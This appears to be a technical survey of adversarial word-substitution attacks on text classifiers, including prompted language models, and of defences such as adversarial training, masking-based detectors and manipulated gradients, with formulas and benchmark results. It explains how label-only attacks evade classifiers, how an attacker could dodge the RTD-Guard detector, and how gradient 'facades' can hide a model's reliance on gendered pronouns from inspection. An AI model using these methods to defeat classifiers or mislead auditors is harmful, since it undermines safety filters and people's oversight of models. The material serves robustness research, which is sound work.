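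An attacker could rank words by the length of $v$, but with ten neighbours per word, a 20-word review would need 200 queries, compared with 20 for removal. The attacker would also learn from those queries how much each swap lowered the confidence score, and could rank the words by their best swap, much as PWWS does, without estimating a gradient. With images, by contrast, the test steps are usually too small to fool the classifier and are useful only for estimating the gradient.

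All of these estimates need confidence scores. An attacker who sees only labels has to look for the boundary where the label changes instead.

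## Ranking words when only the label is returned

Suppose a classifier labels a review positive with a confidence score of 0.857. The score drops to 0.70 without "moving", 0.73 without "funny", and 0.80 without "warm", so an attacker who can read the scores would change "moving" first. If the attacker sees only the label, it is "positive" every time, and all three words look equally unimportant.

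Removing two words at once may also leave the label unchanged. If the effects on the logit add up, removing both "moving" and "funny" leaves a score of 0.51, and the label changes only when "warm" is removed too. The attacker then knows that removing all three words changes the label, but not which word matters most.

A label reveals one word's influence only when the rest of the text is close enough to the decision boundary for that word to change the label. Label-only attacks get close to the boundary by changing many words at once. Some start from a heavily altered text that the classifier already gets wrong and work back towards the original. Others hide random groups of words in the original to find out which words to attack.

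### Working back from a misclassified text

Maheshwary and colleagues published an early attack that works backwards in 2021. According to *TextHacker* (2022), it replaces many words with random synonyms to get a misclassified text, then uses a genetic algorithm to bring that text closer to the original. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, describe the starting procedure that later attacks share with it:

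1. Replace randomly chosen words with random synonyms of the same part of speech until the label changes.
2. Put original words back wherever the text stays misclassified without the change.

The second step ranks words crudely. Suppose the review above also contains "tidy", whose removal lowers the confidence score to 0.82, and that replacing any of the words with its synonym has the same effect as removing it. Changing all four words gives a score of 0.35, so the label is now negative. Restoring either "moving" or "funny" makes it positive again, so both must stay changed. Restoring "warm" raises the score only to 0.44, so the label stays negative and the attacker can leave "warm" restored. Restoring "tidy" as well would raise the score to 0.51 and make the label positive, so "tidy" must stay changed. The attacker has used four queries to find which words must stay changed. The result depends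 on the order, though, because an attacker who tried "tidy" before "warm" would have restored "tidy" instead.

HQA-Attack first restores as many original words as it can. It then estimates how important each remaining changed position is and looks for a synonym closer in meaning to the original word. To avoid querying the whole list of synonyms, it tests one of them to find a promising direction. TextHacker keeps a table of word importance and updates it based on which earlier changes flipped the label.

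### A gradient from labels

An attacker with a text near the boundary can also estimate which way the boundary lies. The usual method comes from attacks on images. The attacker adds small random vectors $u_1, \dots, u_K$ to the input and queries the classifier each time. Let $s_k$ be $+1$ if the result is on the wrong side of the boundary and $-1$ if it is on the right side. The estimate is

$$v = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k\, u_k.$$

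Vectors that led to the wrong side keep their direction and the others are reversed, so the average tends to point across the boundary. Far from the boundary, every $s_k$ is the same, so the average is only noise.

Guo and colleagues credit the TextHoaxer attack with bringing this kind of gradient estimation to label-only attacks on text. TextHoaxer works in embedding space, with a separate vector for each word. LeapAttack (2022) alternates between vectors and real words, because the attacker can submit only words. It uses the estimated directions to choose both the positions and the synonyms.

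Gradients estimated from labels alone are a poor substitute for white-box gradients. A 20-word review with 300-dimensional embeddings has a gradient with 6,000 entries, and each query gives the attacker one yes-or-no answer about it. The estimate is also for the altered text, where the important words may differ from those in the original.

### Hiding random groups of words

LimeAttack stays with the original text. It makes as many copies as the text has words, masks a random selection of words in each, and records the labels. It then fits

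$$g(v) = \theta_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \theta_i v_i,$$

where $v_i$ is 1 if word $i$ is present and 0 if it is masked, and $g$ predicts whether the label stays the same. The coefficient $\theta_i$ is the word's importance.

We can mask four words in only 16 ways, so we can compute the example's coefficients exactly. The label changes in three of the 16 copies, and all three hide both "moving" and "funny".

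| Word | Confidence after removal | Label after removal | Coefficient from all 16 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| moving | 0.70 | positive | 0.375 |
| funny | 0.73 | positive | 0.375 |
| warm | 0.80 | positive | 0.125 |
| tidy | 0.82 | positive | 0.125 |

The coefficients separate the two stronger words from the two weaker ones, which removing one word at a time couldn't do from labels alone, but they can't order the words within each pair.

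Masking groups of words also exposes redundant words. In the earlier example with "superb", "brilliant" and "enjoyable", the label stayed positive as long as either "superb" or "brilliant" was present. Fitting the model to all eight masked versions gives those two words coefficients of 0.5 and "enjoyable" a coefficient of 0. Removing one word at a time ranked the two decisive words last, even with access to the confidence scores.

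Real attacks have far fewer labels than they need for this. For an 18-word review, LimeAttack has 18 labels from which to estimate 19 numbers. The texts in its Yahoo topic dataset average 151 words, so querying one copy per word would use up its limit of 100 queries before the attack started changing the text. It presumably uses fewer copies for these texts.

*LimeAttack* reports results at that budget and counts an attack as successful only if it changes less than 10% of the words. Against BERT, it succeeded on 29.2% of MR reviews, compared with 26.5% to 27.0% for four attacks that start from an altered text. On SNLI it succeeded on 29.1%, compared with 28.3% for the best of the others. It changed 5.9% of the words on MR and 8.4% on SNLI.

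These leads are small, but a comparison with random order gives better evidence that the ranking works. With a limit of 1,000 queries, the same attack on BERT succeeded on 39.3% of MR reviews when it used its own ranking and on 30.1% when it took the words in random order. On SST-2 the figures were 36.5% and 32.1%. On both datasets, the ranking also lowered the percentage of words changed by half a percentage point.

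The linear model isn't worth using when confidence scores are available. *LimeAttack* put its coefficients into a score-based attack on MR and compared them with ordinary deletion. Against BERT, deletion and the linear model gave figures of 8.2% and 8.1%, but deletion changed 16.3% of the words and the linear model 17.4%. Deletion also changed about half a point fewer words against a CNN and an LSTM, with no difference in success. (The paper labels the 8.2% and 8.1% as success rates, but they look like the accuracy left after the attack.)

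A comparison of LimeAttack, which sees only labels, with TextFooler, which uses confidence scores, suggests that an attacker without scores mainly needs more queries. With no query limit, LimeAttack succeeded on 47.6% of MR reviews against BERT using 821 queries on average, and TextFooler succeeded on 46.5% using 51. Ranking the words explains little of that gap, since it takes only about 18 queries per review. Most of the extra queries go to the search for substitutes, where the attacker can't tell whether a swap has helped until the label changes. LimeAttack therefore keeps ten partly altered texts at a time, some chosen for high similarity to the original, some for low similarity and some at random.

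### Looking for words that hold the label in place

VIWHard, an attack from 2025, finds important words without querying the victim model. It trains a discriminator on a local surrogate model to recognise them, gets substitutes from a masked language model, and uses a genetic algorithm to combine them. As with other surrogate-based attacks, the victim may rely on different words from the surrogate.

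Liang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *PivotAttack*, query the victim but look for sets of words instead of scoring words separately. Their attack searches for a small set $S$ that keeps the label in place while it randomly masks everything else. The quantity it estimates is the retention precision,

$$p_S = \Pr\big(\text{the label stays the same} \mid \text{every word in } S \text{ is present}\big).$$

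It starts with single words, keeps the one with the highest estimate, and adds words until $p_S$ reaches 0.85. Then it replaces the words in the set. In the review phrase "shaping one great character interaction throughline", "great" had the highest estimate but was below the threshold, and adding "character" was enough to reach it.

For single words, this should give the same ranking as LimeAttack's linear model. If the attacker masks each word independently with probability $q$, and $p_0$ is the chance that the label stays the same with no word protected, then $p_i - p_0 = q\,\theta_i$ for an unweighted fit with enough samples. In the four-word example, $p_i$ is 1 for "moving" and "funny" and 0.875 for the other two. The methods can differ only in the second and later words they choose, or because they use their few queries differently.

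Replacing a word that is enough to hold the label doesn't always change the label. In the earlier example, keeping "superb" guarantees a positive label, so the search would stop there. But replacing "superb" doesn't change the label while "brilliant" is still in the review. PivotAttack partly allows for this by moving on to other words, in order of their estimates, if it has queries left.

The attack treats the choice of which sets to test more often as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has to find the best of several slot machines with a limited number of plays. The method guarantees that the chosen set is within $\epsilon$ of the best one with probability at least $1-\delta$. With the published settings, $\epsilon = 0.9$ and $\delta = 0.85$, this guarantee is very weak, since the set only has to be within 0.9 of the best with probability at least 0.15. The search may use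 80 of the 100 queries. If each candidate needs its own five samples, as the settings suggest, a single pass over the words of an 18-word review would take 90 queries, which exceeds that limit.

The ranking nevertheless helped. With 100 queries against an LSTM, PivotAttack succeeded on 50.6% of MR reviews using the sets it found and 46.0% using random sets. On Yelp the figures were 16.8% and 13.7%.

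Liang, Xiao and colleagues also tested two small language models, Gemma 3 (1 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion). "Zero-shot" means the model classified texts from a prompt, without training on the task. The table gives success rates with 100 queries and, in brackets, the share of words changed. The second column shows how often the model was wrong before any attack.

| Victim and dataset | Already wrong | PivotAttack | LimeAttack | VIWHard | LeapAttack |
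|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, MR | 15.0% | 47.5% (5.9%) | 40.1% (5.8%) | 36.3% (5.5%) | 37.6% (5.0%) |
| BERT, Yelp | 3.5% | 9.7% (1.0%) | 7.2% (2.6%) | 8.2% (1.2%) | 6.1% (2.6%) |
| BERT, SNLI | 10.9% | 25.8% (7.9%) | 25.3% (8.0%) | 24.1% (7.8%) | 24.4% (7.6%) |
| Gemma 3 zero-shot, MR | 28.5% | 62.2% (4.8%) | 51.2% (4.9%) | 56.9% (4.2%) | 60.3% (4.6%) |
| Qwen2.5 zero-shot, MR | 20.3% | 44.1% (6.4%) | 43.1% (5.3%) | 36.9% (6.0%) | 42.0% (5.1%) |
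| Qwen2.5 fine-tuned, MR | 3.0% | 32.1% (6.4%) | 30.0% (5.5%) | 26.4% (6.0%) | 28.3% (5.7%) |
| Qwen2.5 fine-tuned, Yelp | 1.7% | 3.9% (1.6%) | 3.7% (2.0%) | 2.9% (2.3%) | 3.4% (2.2%) |

PivotAttack leads in every row, though often by only a point or two. The long Yelp reviews are much harder for all the attacks at this budget.

The success rates may be too high, because they may include texts that the model already got wrong. *LimeAttack* defines success as the share of all texts whose label after the attack differs from the correct one, and Liang, Xiao and colleagues describe their measure as consistent with it. On Yahoo topics, zero-shot Qwen2.5 was right only 23.7% of the time before any attack, and the reported success rates run from 82.7% to 93.5%. If earlier errors count, the success rate would be 76.3% before any text was changed. Differences between attacks on the same model would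 remain after correcting for this, because the same errors are counted for each attack.

### Counting past label changes

Guo and colleagues' attack, LBA, begins with a randomly altered text and learns from its own queries which positions matter. It keeps a count $f(j)$ of how often changing position $j$ has produced a misclassified text, and turns the counts into importance scores:

$$A_j = \frac{e^{f(j)}}{\sum_t e^{f(t)}}.$$

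At each step, the attack picks one of the changed positions at random and proposes another synonym for it. It multiplies $A_j$ by a quality score that combines similarity to the original, the number of words changed, grammar and fluency. The product determines the chance that the attack accepts the proposal and uses a query on it. Unlike a greedy search, the attack can return to a position that it has already changed. The exponential makes the scores very sensitive to early chance results, since a position with five more label changes than another gets about 148 times the weight.

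In the experiments, all the label-only attacks used the same procedure to find a starting text, so they succeeded equally often. They differ in how close they then got to the original. These are the results against BERT at the smallest budgets:

| | MR | AG News | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query limit | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 |
| Success, all label-only attacks | 90.7% | 78.0% | 97.1% | 87.3% |
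| Words changed: LBA | 14.0% | 14.3% | 8.2% | 4.2% |
| Words changed: TextHoaxer | 21.6% | 25.4% | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| Words changed: LeapAttack | 23.6% | 31.8% | 23.0% | 19.9% |
| Words changed: HQA-Attack | 25.2% | 33.7% | 23.7% | 17.9% |
| Words changed: Maheshwary and colleagues | 31.0% | 39.3% | 34.2% | 22.9% |

The success rates are far above LimeAttack's because there is no limit on the share of words changed. With 50 queries on MR, TextFooler succeeded on only 13.7% of reviews, even though it had access to the confidence scores. It uses about 20 of those queries to rank the words in an average MR review.

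Changing so many words often changes the meaning. Guo and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o label MR reviews, and it was correct on 91.5% of the originals but only 66.2% of the ones that LBA had altered. Human volunteers gave the original label to 70.4% of the texts made with 100 queries. *LimeAttack*, which changes fewer words, reports that people correctly labelled 81.2% of the original MR reviews and 76.7% of the altered ones.

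LBA's position counts account for only part of its lead. Without them, LBA changed 16.6% of the words on MR instead of 14.0%, about half a word more in a 20-word review. The share of accepted proposals that produced a misclassified text fell from 28.8% to 21.8%. The quality score, which doesn't depend on the counts, probably contributes more.

### Running several attacks in turn

*OASIS* (Chen, Xiao and Liang, 2026) runs three existing attacks in sequence on the same text rather than proposing a new way to rank words. The attacks share a limit of 1,000 queries, and the process stops at the first acceptable result. Chen, Xiao and Liang searched for the best combination and order on 100 MR reviews, with BERT as the victim, and chose HQA-Attack, then VIWHard, then TextHacker. The altered text may differ from the original in at most 10% of its words and must have a similarity score of at least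 0.9.

Chen and colleagues count only texts that the model got right before the attack. Their figures, again with the share of words changed in brackets, are useful for comparing attacks that rank words in the original text with attacks that work backwards:

| Victim and dataset | OASIS | HQA-Attack | LeapAttack | LimeAttack | VIWHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, SST-2 | 44.8% (6.9%) | 43.8% (7.0%) | 18.7% (6.9%) | 31.6% (6.8%) | 25.8% (6.3%) |
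| DistilBERT, Yelp | 75.1% (4.0%) | 73.9% (3.9%) | 52.0% (4.3%) | 19.0% (2.4%) | 12.5% (1.9%) |
| Qwen2.5 fine-tuned, Yelp | 64.2% (4.7%) | 61.3% (4.8%) | 58.8% (4.9%) | 16.2% (3.5%) | 10.4% (2.3%) |
| Qwen2.5 zero-shot, Yelp | 40.1% (2.1%) | 16.1% (2.8%) | 32.2% (2.3%) | 38.3% (2.2%) | 36.1% (1.7%) |
| Qwen2.5 zero-shot, AG News | 60.4% (2.8%) | 19.3% (4.3%) | 31.6% (4.1%) | 53.6% (3.4%) | 45.4% (2.3%) |

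With ten times as many queries, HQA-Attack does far better than LimeAttack on long reviews against DistilBERT and the fine-tuned Qwen2.5. Perhaps randomly masking a long review hardly ever changes an accurate classifier's label, which would leave LimeAttack's linear model with nothing to fit. LimeAttack and VIWHard change fewer words, partly because they succeed only on easier texts. Chen and colleagues make the same point about the weaker combinations they tried.

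The order reverses for the zero-shot model, where LimeAttack and VIWHard do much better than HQA-Attack. A prompted model may change its answer more often when words are removed, so random masking would give LimeAttack more information for ranking them. That wouldn't explain VIWHard's results, since VIWHard ranks words without querying the victim.

The chain gains most where its attacks succeed on different texts. On DistilBERT it beats HQA-Attack alone by about a point on SST-2 and Yelp, but by 4.3 points on AG News and 5.6 on Yahoo topics. Against the fine-tuned Qwen2.5 on Yahoo topics, a chain of the three best individual attacks on the MR reviews reached 49.5%, compared with 56.5% for the OASIS chain. This comparison is hard to trust because the weaker chain also starts with HQA-Attack, so it should have reached at least the 55.8% that HQA-Attack reached alone.

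The similarity limit doesn't guarantee readable text. One of the chain's accepted reviews opens with "coldly are now two signs that".

### When the classifier is a prompted language model

A language model can classify a text if the prompt lists the labels and asks for one of them. The attacker gets a text answer, usually without a probability. *LimeAttack* asked for one word, while Liang, Xiao and colleagues asked for a single digit, 0 for negative and 1 for positive, and left out texts that the model refused to classify.

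If the model answers only from the list, the methods above need little change. On 100 MR reviews, with 100 queries per review, LimeAttack succeeded on 28% with the language model Flan-T5, which was 93% accurate, and on 52% with a version of DeBERTa that was 79% accurate. With only 100 reviews, each rate has a standard error of four or five points, and part of the gap may come from reviews that DeBERTa already got wrong. Guo and colleagues attacked the 7-billion-parameter chat models Llama 2 and Vicuna with 50 queries per MR review. The attacks succeeded on 89.6% of reviews with Llama 2 and 96.6% with Vicuna. LBA changed 14.9% of the words with Llama 2 and 11.4% with Vicuna, compared with 21.0% and 14.8% for the next-best attack.

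Masking may work differently on these models. For a model with no mask token, a mask marker in the prompt is unusual text, so the answer may depend on the marker as well as on the missing word. Many language models also generate words partly at random, so the same review may get two different labels. Guo and colleagues used a low randomness setting for Llama 2 and Vicuna, but an attacker who can't control that setting would have to repeat queries to tell a real label change from chance.

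A model may also answer with a label that isn't on the list, such as "happy" when the options include "joy" and "love". An attacker who counts every new answer as a label change would learn little about which words matter. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* handles this with its surrogate model, which predicts one of three clusters of similar texts and answers instead of an exact label. For each text, the attack finds the cluster farthest from it in meaning. It ranks words by how much removing each one raises the surrogate's confidence in that cluster, then replaces them with synonyms that raise it further. "Happy" and "joy" will probably fall into the same cluster, so the difference between them doesn't affect the ranking.

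Against two commercial language models, this method succeeded with a single query on an average of 45.5% of short messages labelled by emotion and 41.4% of film-review sentences graded from very negative to very positive. When the attacker could submit five candidates and needed only one to work, both averages rose to about 69%. However, any change from the original answer counted as a success. A review's change from "very positive" to "positive" counted as much as a change to "very negative". A switch from "joy" to "happy" also counted, although the clusters were meant to keep such switches from counting.

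## How defenders use the same scores

The defender of a text classifier usually owns it. They can compute its gradients and query it as often as their hardware allows, so they can choose between gradients and removal based on computing time and accuracy. (A company that rents a hosted classifier and wants to screen the texts it sends there can't compute gradients, because it sees only what an outside attacker sees.) The defender doesn't know whether anyone has altered a text and has no original to compare it with.

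### Training on attacked texts

In adversarial training, the defender attacks the classifier's own training texts, gives the altered texts their correct labels, and trains on them together with the originals. The model changes as it learns, so the defender has to repeat the attack for each epoch (one pass through the training data).

Yoo and Qi designed their method, A2T, to make this practical. It trains normally for one epoch and adversarially for three. Before each adversarial epoch, it attacks training texts in random order until the successful attacks amount to 20% of the training set. For their 20,000 IMDB reviews, that means 4,000 adversarial examples. A2T's attack succeeded on 42.9% of test reviews against an ordinary BERT model. At that rate, producing 4,000 examples would take about 9,300 attacks, and ranking the words in that many reviews by deletion would take about two million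 forward passes per epoch.

The A2T paper reports how long three attacks took on 1,000 IMDB reviews. TextFooler took 17,268 seconds, and the same attack with gradient ranking took 8,760. A2T's own attack, which also uses a smaller sentence encoder to check similarity, took 5,988. At those speeds, 10,000 attacks would take about 48, 24 and 17 hours.

Using the gradient saves a surprising amount of time, since deletion scores account for only about a fifth of TextFooler's queries by Jin and colleagues' count. The timings don't include success rates, so the two versions may also have differed in how long they searched for substitutes.

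This table shows attack success rates against BERT after ordinary training and after A2T. PSO is a population-based attack that doesn't rank words.

| Attack | IMDB | MR | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 42.9% → 12.7% | 20.9% → 13.2% | 25.4% → 11.5% | 53.3% → 15.6% |
| TextFooler | 85.0% → 66.0% | 91.6% → 90.6% | 55.9% → 57.9% | 97.5% → 92.2% |
| PWWS | 87.5% → 70.9% | 82.1% → 80.4% | 67.9% → 65.4% | 98.5% → 97.5% |
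| PSO | 43.8% → 16.5% | 81.6% → 73.2% | 40.3% → 26.4% | 92.1% → 89.1% |

Training on adversarial examples helped most against the attack that generated them. It helped substantially against TextFooler and PWWS only on IMDB. Accuracy on unaltered texts changed by at most about half a point.

Testing the trained model on old adversarial examples would have made it look much more robust. On IMDB, it correctly classified 94.0% of the TextFooler examples that had fooled the ordinary model, but new TextFooler attacks against the trained model succeeded on 66.0% of reviews.

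Yoo and Qi didn't train a model on examples from a deletion ranking, so their results can't show whether the faster gradient ranking makes the model less robust. The choice of ranking may matter little here, because an attacker needs to change the label of one particular text, while a defender whose attack fails can move on to another text and lose only computing time.

### Highlighting words for human attackers

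Gradients can also help people find a classifier's mistakes. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to detect when the last sentence of a short story excerpt introduces an injury. They used it to filter a story-writing model's output and wanted it to miss as few injuries as possible.

Contractors looked for excerpts that described an injury but got a low injury score. In the last of three rounds, they used a writing tool that highlighted the most influential tokens, based on the norm of the gradient of the classifier's output. When a contractor clicked on a token, the tool listed plausible replacements from a language model. It queried the classifier to sort them by how much each lowered the score.

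The gradient suits an interactive tool because the ranking can change with every edit. An excerpt could have up to 256 tokens, so updating the highlights by deleting one token at a time could take 256 forward passes after each edit.

Ziegler and colleagues measured how long contractors took to find one adversarial example, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Classifier | Without the tool | With the tool |
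|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 20 minutes (16–24) | 13 minutes (12–14) |
| After adversarial training | 44 minutes (31–67) | 26 minutes (24–29) |

The tool cut the time by 35% to 41%, but the experiment didn't measure the effects of the highlighting and the list of replacements separately. In a follow-up later that year, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, Redwood Research confirmed that nobody had analysed them separately. The list may account for most of the time saved, since it showed the real effect of each change, while ranking words by gradient norm was often only slightly better than random order in the benchmark by Yoo and colleagues.

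Adversarial training roughly doubled the time contractors needed to write each example that fooled the classifier, with or without the tool. But on 100,033 ordinary excerpts, the classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injuries both before and after this training. Redwood Research's follow-up was also much less positive about robustness than its first announcement. A researcher using the tool took only about 40 minutes to write an excerpt with a blatant injury that the final classifier rated as almost certainly safe. Redwood Research suspected that the classifier had partly learned to spot signs that contractors had written an example.

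### Masking words to expose an attack

A defender can also try to detect altered texts as they arrive. Most attacks stop as soon as the label changes, which leaves the text close to the decision boundary. Masking the word that changed the label may therefore restore the original label.

Suppose "funny" adds 1 to a review's logit for "positive" and the rest of the review adds another 1, which gives a confidence score of 0.88. An attacker replaces "funny" with "laughable", which contributes -1.5 instead of 1, and the label becomes negative with a score of 0.62. If the defender masks "laughable", the score for "negative" drops to 0.27 and the label changes back. Masking "funny" in the original review would lower the score for "positive" only from 0.88 to 0.73.

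This works because "laughable" counts towards the wrong label. If the attacker had instead replaced several words of praise with bland ones that don't affect the logit, masking the bland words wouldn't change the logit either, so it wouldn't expose the substitutions.

The defender still has to find the right word to mask. Word-level differential reaction (WDR), a detector from 2022, deletes every word in turn and trains a second classifier on the resulting changes in confidence. In *GradMask*, Moon, Joty and Chi (2022) use gradients to pick the suspicious tokens and then mask them. They report that this takes about one forward and one backward pass. The first version of the method in *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2025) masked every word in turn and had a language model fill the gaps. The later version uses gradients to skip words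 that are unlikely to help.

*RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) finds the words without either score, using a ready-made language model trained to recognise which words in a text another model has replaced. It masks the five tokens this model rates most likely to be replacements and flags the text if the classifier's confidence changes by more than 0.3. This takes two queries to the classifier and no gradients, so a company that rents its classifier can also use it.

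Zhu and colleagues compared the three detectors on three datasets, using four attacks against BERT. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen altered text gets a higher detection score than a randomly chosen unaltered one. The averages cover all 12 combinations of dataset and attack, and the times are for 2,444 news items.

| Detector | Finds words by | Average AUC | Range | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
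| WDR | Deleting each word | 96.5% | 95.3–97.5% | 384 s |
| GradMask | Gradient | 96.1% | 93.7–98.2% | 168 s |
| RTD-Guard | Separate language model | 98.1% | 96.5–98.9% | 35 s |

Removal and gradients performed almost equally here, each with the higher AUC in six of the 12 combinations. But WDR and GradMask also differ in how they use the scores, so this comparison doesn't test the rankings alone. GradMask's time looks too long, probably because the implementation was slow. Classifying the same news items took 8.9 seconds with one forward pass, so two forward passes and a backward pass should take around 30 or 40 seconds.

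Zhu and colleagues argue that importance rankings mislead a defender because the attacker ranks words for the original label, while the defender has to rank them for the wrong one. This can't be the whole explanation, because with two classes the gradients of the loss for either label are multiples of the same vector, so the gradient norm ranks the words of a given text identically for both. A removal score depends on the label, but in the example above, ranking words for the wrong label helps the defender because "laughable" supports that label and so ranks first.

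The other, stronger argument for RTD-Guard over GradMask is that unaltered texts also contain influential words. As GradMask masks more words, it starts to remove those that express the opinion in an unaltered review, which lowers the classifier's confidence and causes a false alarm. RTD-Guard looks for words that don't fit their context. In an unaltered text, these are more often names or rare words, which matter less to the classification.

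Even a very good detector may be hard to use when attacks are rare. With a threshold that flags 10% of unaltered texts, RTD-Guard caught an average of 98% of altered ones. If 10 texts in 10,000 are altered, it would raise about 10 correct alarms and 999 false ones. The attacks in these tests also weren't designed to evade a detector. An attacker who knew about RTD-Guard could run the same language model and avoid any substitute that the model flags.

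### Which ranking finds the altered words

Tuck and Verma compared several rankings within one detector, GPS. It masks each of the 20 top-ranked words in turn and measures how far the classifier's internal representation of the text moves. If $\mathbf{e}$ is the average of the final-layer vectors for the full text and $\tilde{\mathbf{e}}_k$ is the average with word $k$ masked, the word's sensitivity is

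$$s_k = 1 - \cos(\mathbf{e}, \tilde{\mathbf{e}}_k).$$

A small recurrent network then takes the sensitivities and importance scores in text order and classifies the text as altered or unaltered. Training it requires labelled examples of both.

The experiments covered three datasets, three attacks and two victim models, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. Half the texts were successful adversarial examples, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. These are the average accuracies for each attack:

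| Ranking | BERT-Attack | TextFooler | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 83.2% | 89.4% | 92.9% |
| Gradient combined with attention | 79.6% | 85.1% | 89.3% |
| Attention | 72.5% | 79.3% | 85.4% |
| Random | 71.0% | 78.3% | 83.4% |

Tuck and Verma claim an accuracy of over 85%. The average across all 18 combinations is 88.5%, but five of the six BERT-Attack results are below 85%, the lowest at 75.5%.

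The gradient did find altered words well. On Yelp with RoBERTa, the 20 words it ranked highest included more than 80% of the altered words when the attack had changed one to six words. On AG News and Yelp, rankings that found more of the altered words also gave more accurate detection, but on IMDB the two were not significantly related. Tuck and Verma didn't test ranking words by removing them.

The gradient's lead over random order may come partly from the importance scores the detector receives, rather than from which words are masked. These scores are real gradient norms when the gradient chooses the words, but a constant 1 for every word chosen at random. Masking random words moved the representation 1.88 times as far in altered texts as in unaltered ones, and masking the words with the largest gradients raised this ratio only to 1.93.

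Those norms depend on the classifier's confidence. With two classes, the gradient of the loss is the gradient of the logit multiplied by $1-p$, where $p$ is the confidence score of the predicted label. This factor is 0.01 for a typical unaltered text with a score of 0.99, and 0.40 for an altered text that has just crossed the boundary with a score of 0.60. Unless the norms are rescaled, the detector could learn to flag texts just because all their gradients are large. Giving the detector the true gradient norms of randomly chosen words would test this.

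Detection also depends on which attacks the detector was trained on. When Tuck and Verma trained GPS on DeepWordBug's misspellings and tested it on BERT-Attack's substitutions, its F1 score, which combines the share of altered texts caught with the share of alarms that are correct, fell from 0.943 to 0.649, below the 0.667 that flagging every text would have scored. The score fell much less or not at all when training and testing differed only between TextFooler and DeepWordBug, or between Yelp and IMDB.

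### Making the gradient point at the wrong words

A model's owner can change its gradients without changing its predictions. Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, did this by adding the output of a small second network, which they call a facade, to that of the original classifier:

$$\tilde f(x) = f(x) + g(x).$$

The facade $g$ is trained to give every class about the same score, so that it hardly affects the prediction, and to have very large gradients at chosen words. The two networks' weights can be interleaved so that the result loads as a single ordinary model.

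A function can be nearly flat overall and still have a steep slope at almost every point if it consists of tiny, rapid ripples. Take the earlier classifier with "superb" and "enjoyable", let $t$ be 1 if the review contains "the" and 0 if it doesn't, and add $0.01\sin(1000\,t)$ to the logit. These are the scores for a review that contains all three words:

| | superb | enjoyable | the |
|---|---|---|---|
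| Gradient of the logit | 0.059 | 0.800 | 5.624 |
| Fall in the logit on removal | 1.990 | 0.800 | 0.008 |

The gradient now ranks "the" first by a wide margin, but removal still ranks it last. In general, if the facade's output always stays between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, it can change the drop in the logit by at most $2\epsilon$ when a word is removed, however steep its slopes are.

Wang and colleagues tested this on BERT. In one version, the facade had large gradients at stop words. The sentiment classifier's predictions stayed the same 99% of the time, but the share of sentences where a stop word had the highest gradient-times-embedding score rose from 13.9% to 97.2%. For entailment, it rose from 5.1% to 79.2%. They also ran HotFlip, repeatedly replacing the token with the largest gradient norm. It replaced stop words first, so it needed more replacements to change the label.

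They didn't test removal. They argue that black-box methods such as LIME and SHAP, which use only the model's outputs, would be unaffected, and the same reasoning applies to deleting words. This assumes that the facade stays flat on incomplete texts as well as ordinary ones. Their results for integrated gradients offer some indirect support, because averaging the gradient along a path largely cancels the ripples. With this method, a stop word ranked first in 10.0% of sentiment sentences both before and after the change. But when they also trained the original classifier to have small gradients, the figure rose to 46.7%, so averaging isn't a complete safeguard.

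A facade would therefore do little as a defence. It would mislead an attacker who ranks words only by gradient, but anyone with the model's parameters can also delete words and compare the results. The greater risk is to people who trust a model that someone else built. Wang and colleagues used a facade to hide a classifier's reliance on gendered pronouns from anyone inspecting it with gradients. A defender who downloads such a model and protects it with GradMask or GPS could end up masking stop words.

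A defender could also try to mislead attackers who rank words by removing them. A hosted classifier might detect texts that contain mask tokens or obvious gaps and return a fixed score for them. But the attacker could instead rank words by replacing them with synonyms, which produces ordinary-looking texts that the classifier has to score normally.

### Returning less information

The owner of a hosted classifier can also round its confidence scores or withhold them. Rounding hides larger changes in the logit when the classifier is very confident. If a review scores 0.999 and the service returns two decimal places, the displayed score stays at 1.00 unless removing a word lowers the logit by about 1.6.

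When a prediction is less confident, an attacker can still rank the words from coarsely rounded scores. Rounded to one decimal place, the scores for the review with "superb" and "enjoyable" are 0.9 for the full text, 0.5 without "superb" and 0.7 without "enjoyable", so "superb" still ranks higher. In the earlier review with "moving", "funny", "warm" and "tidy", removing each word in turn would give 0.7, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.8. Those four removals are enough to separate "moving" and "funny" from the weaker "warm" and "tidy", while an attacker who saw only labels needed all 16 masked copies to do so.

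An attacker can also get around rounded confidence scores by first changing a few words in any order. Once the score has fallen, changes to the remaining words begin to show up despite the rounding, so rounding mostly adds queries at the start of an attack.

Withholding the scores altogether forces an attacker to make many more queries, though label-only attacks and rankings from a surrogate model still work. Honest users lose the scores too, and a customer who screens texts for a rented classifier needs them to run WDR or RTD-Guard. If the scores were rounded to two decimal places instead, RTD-Guard would still work because it looks for a change of about 0.3, but WDR would lose many of the small changes it records for individual words.
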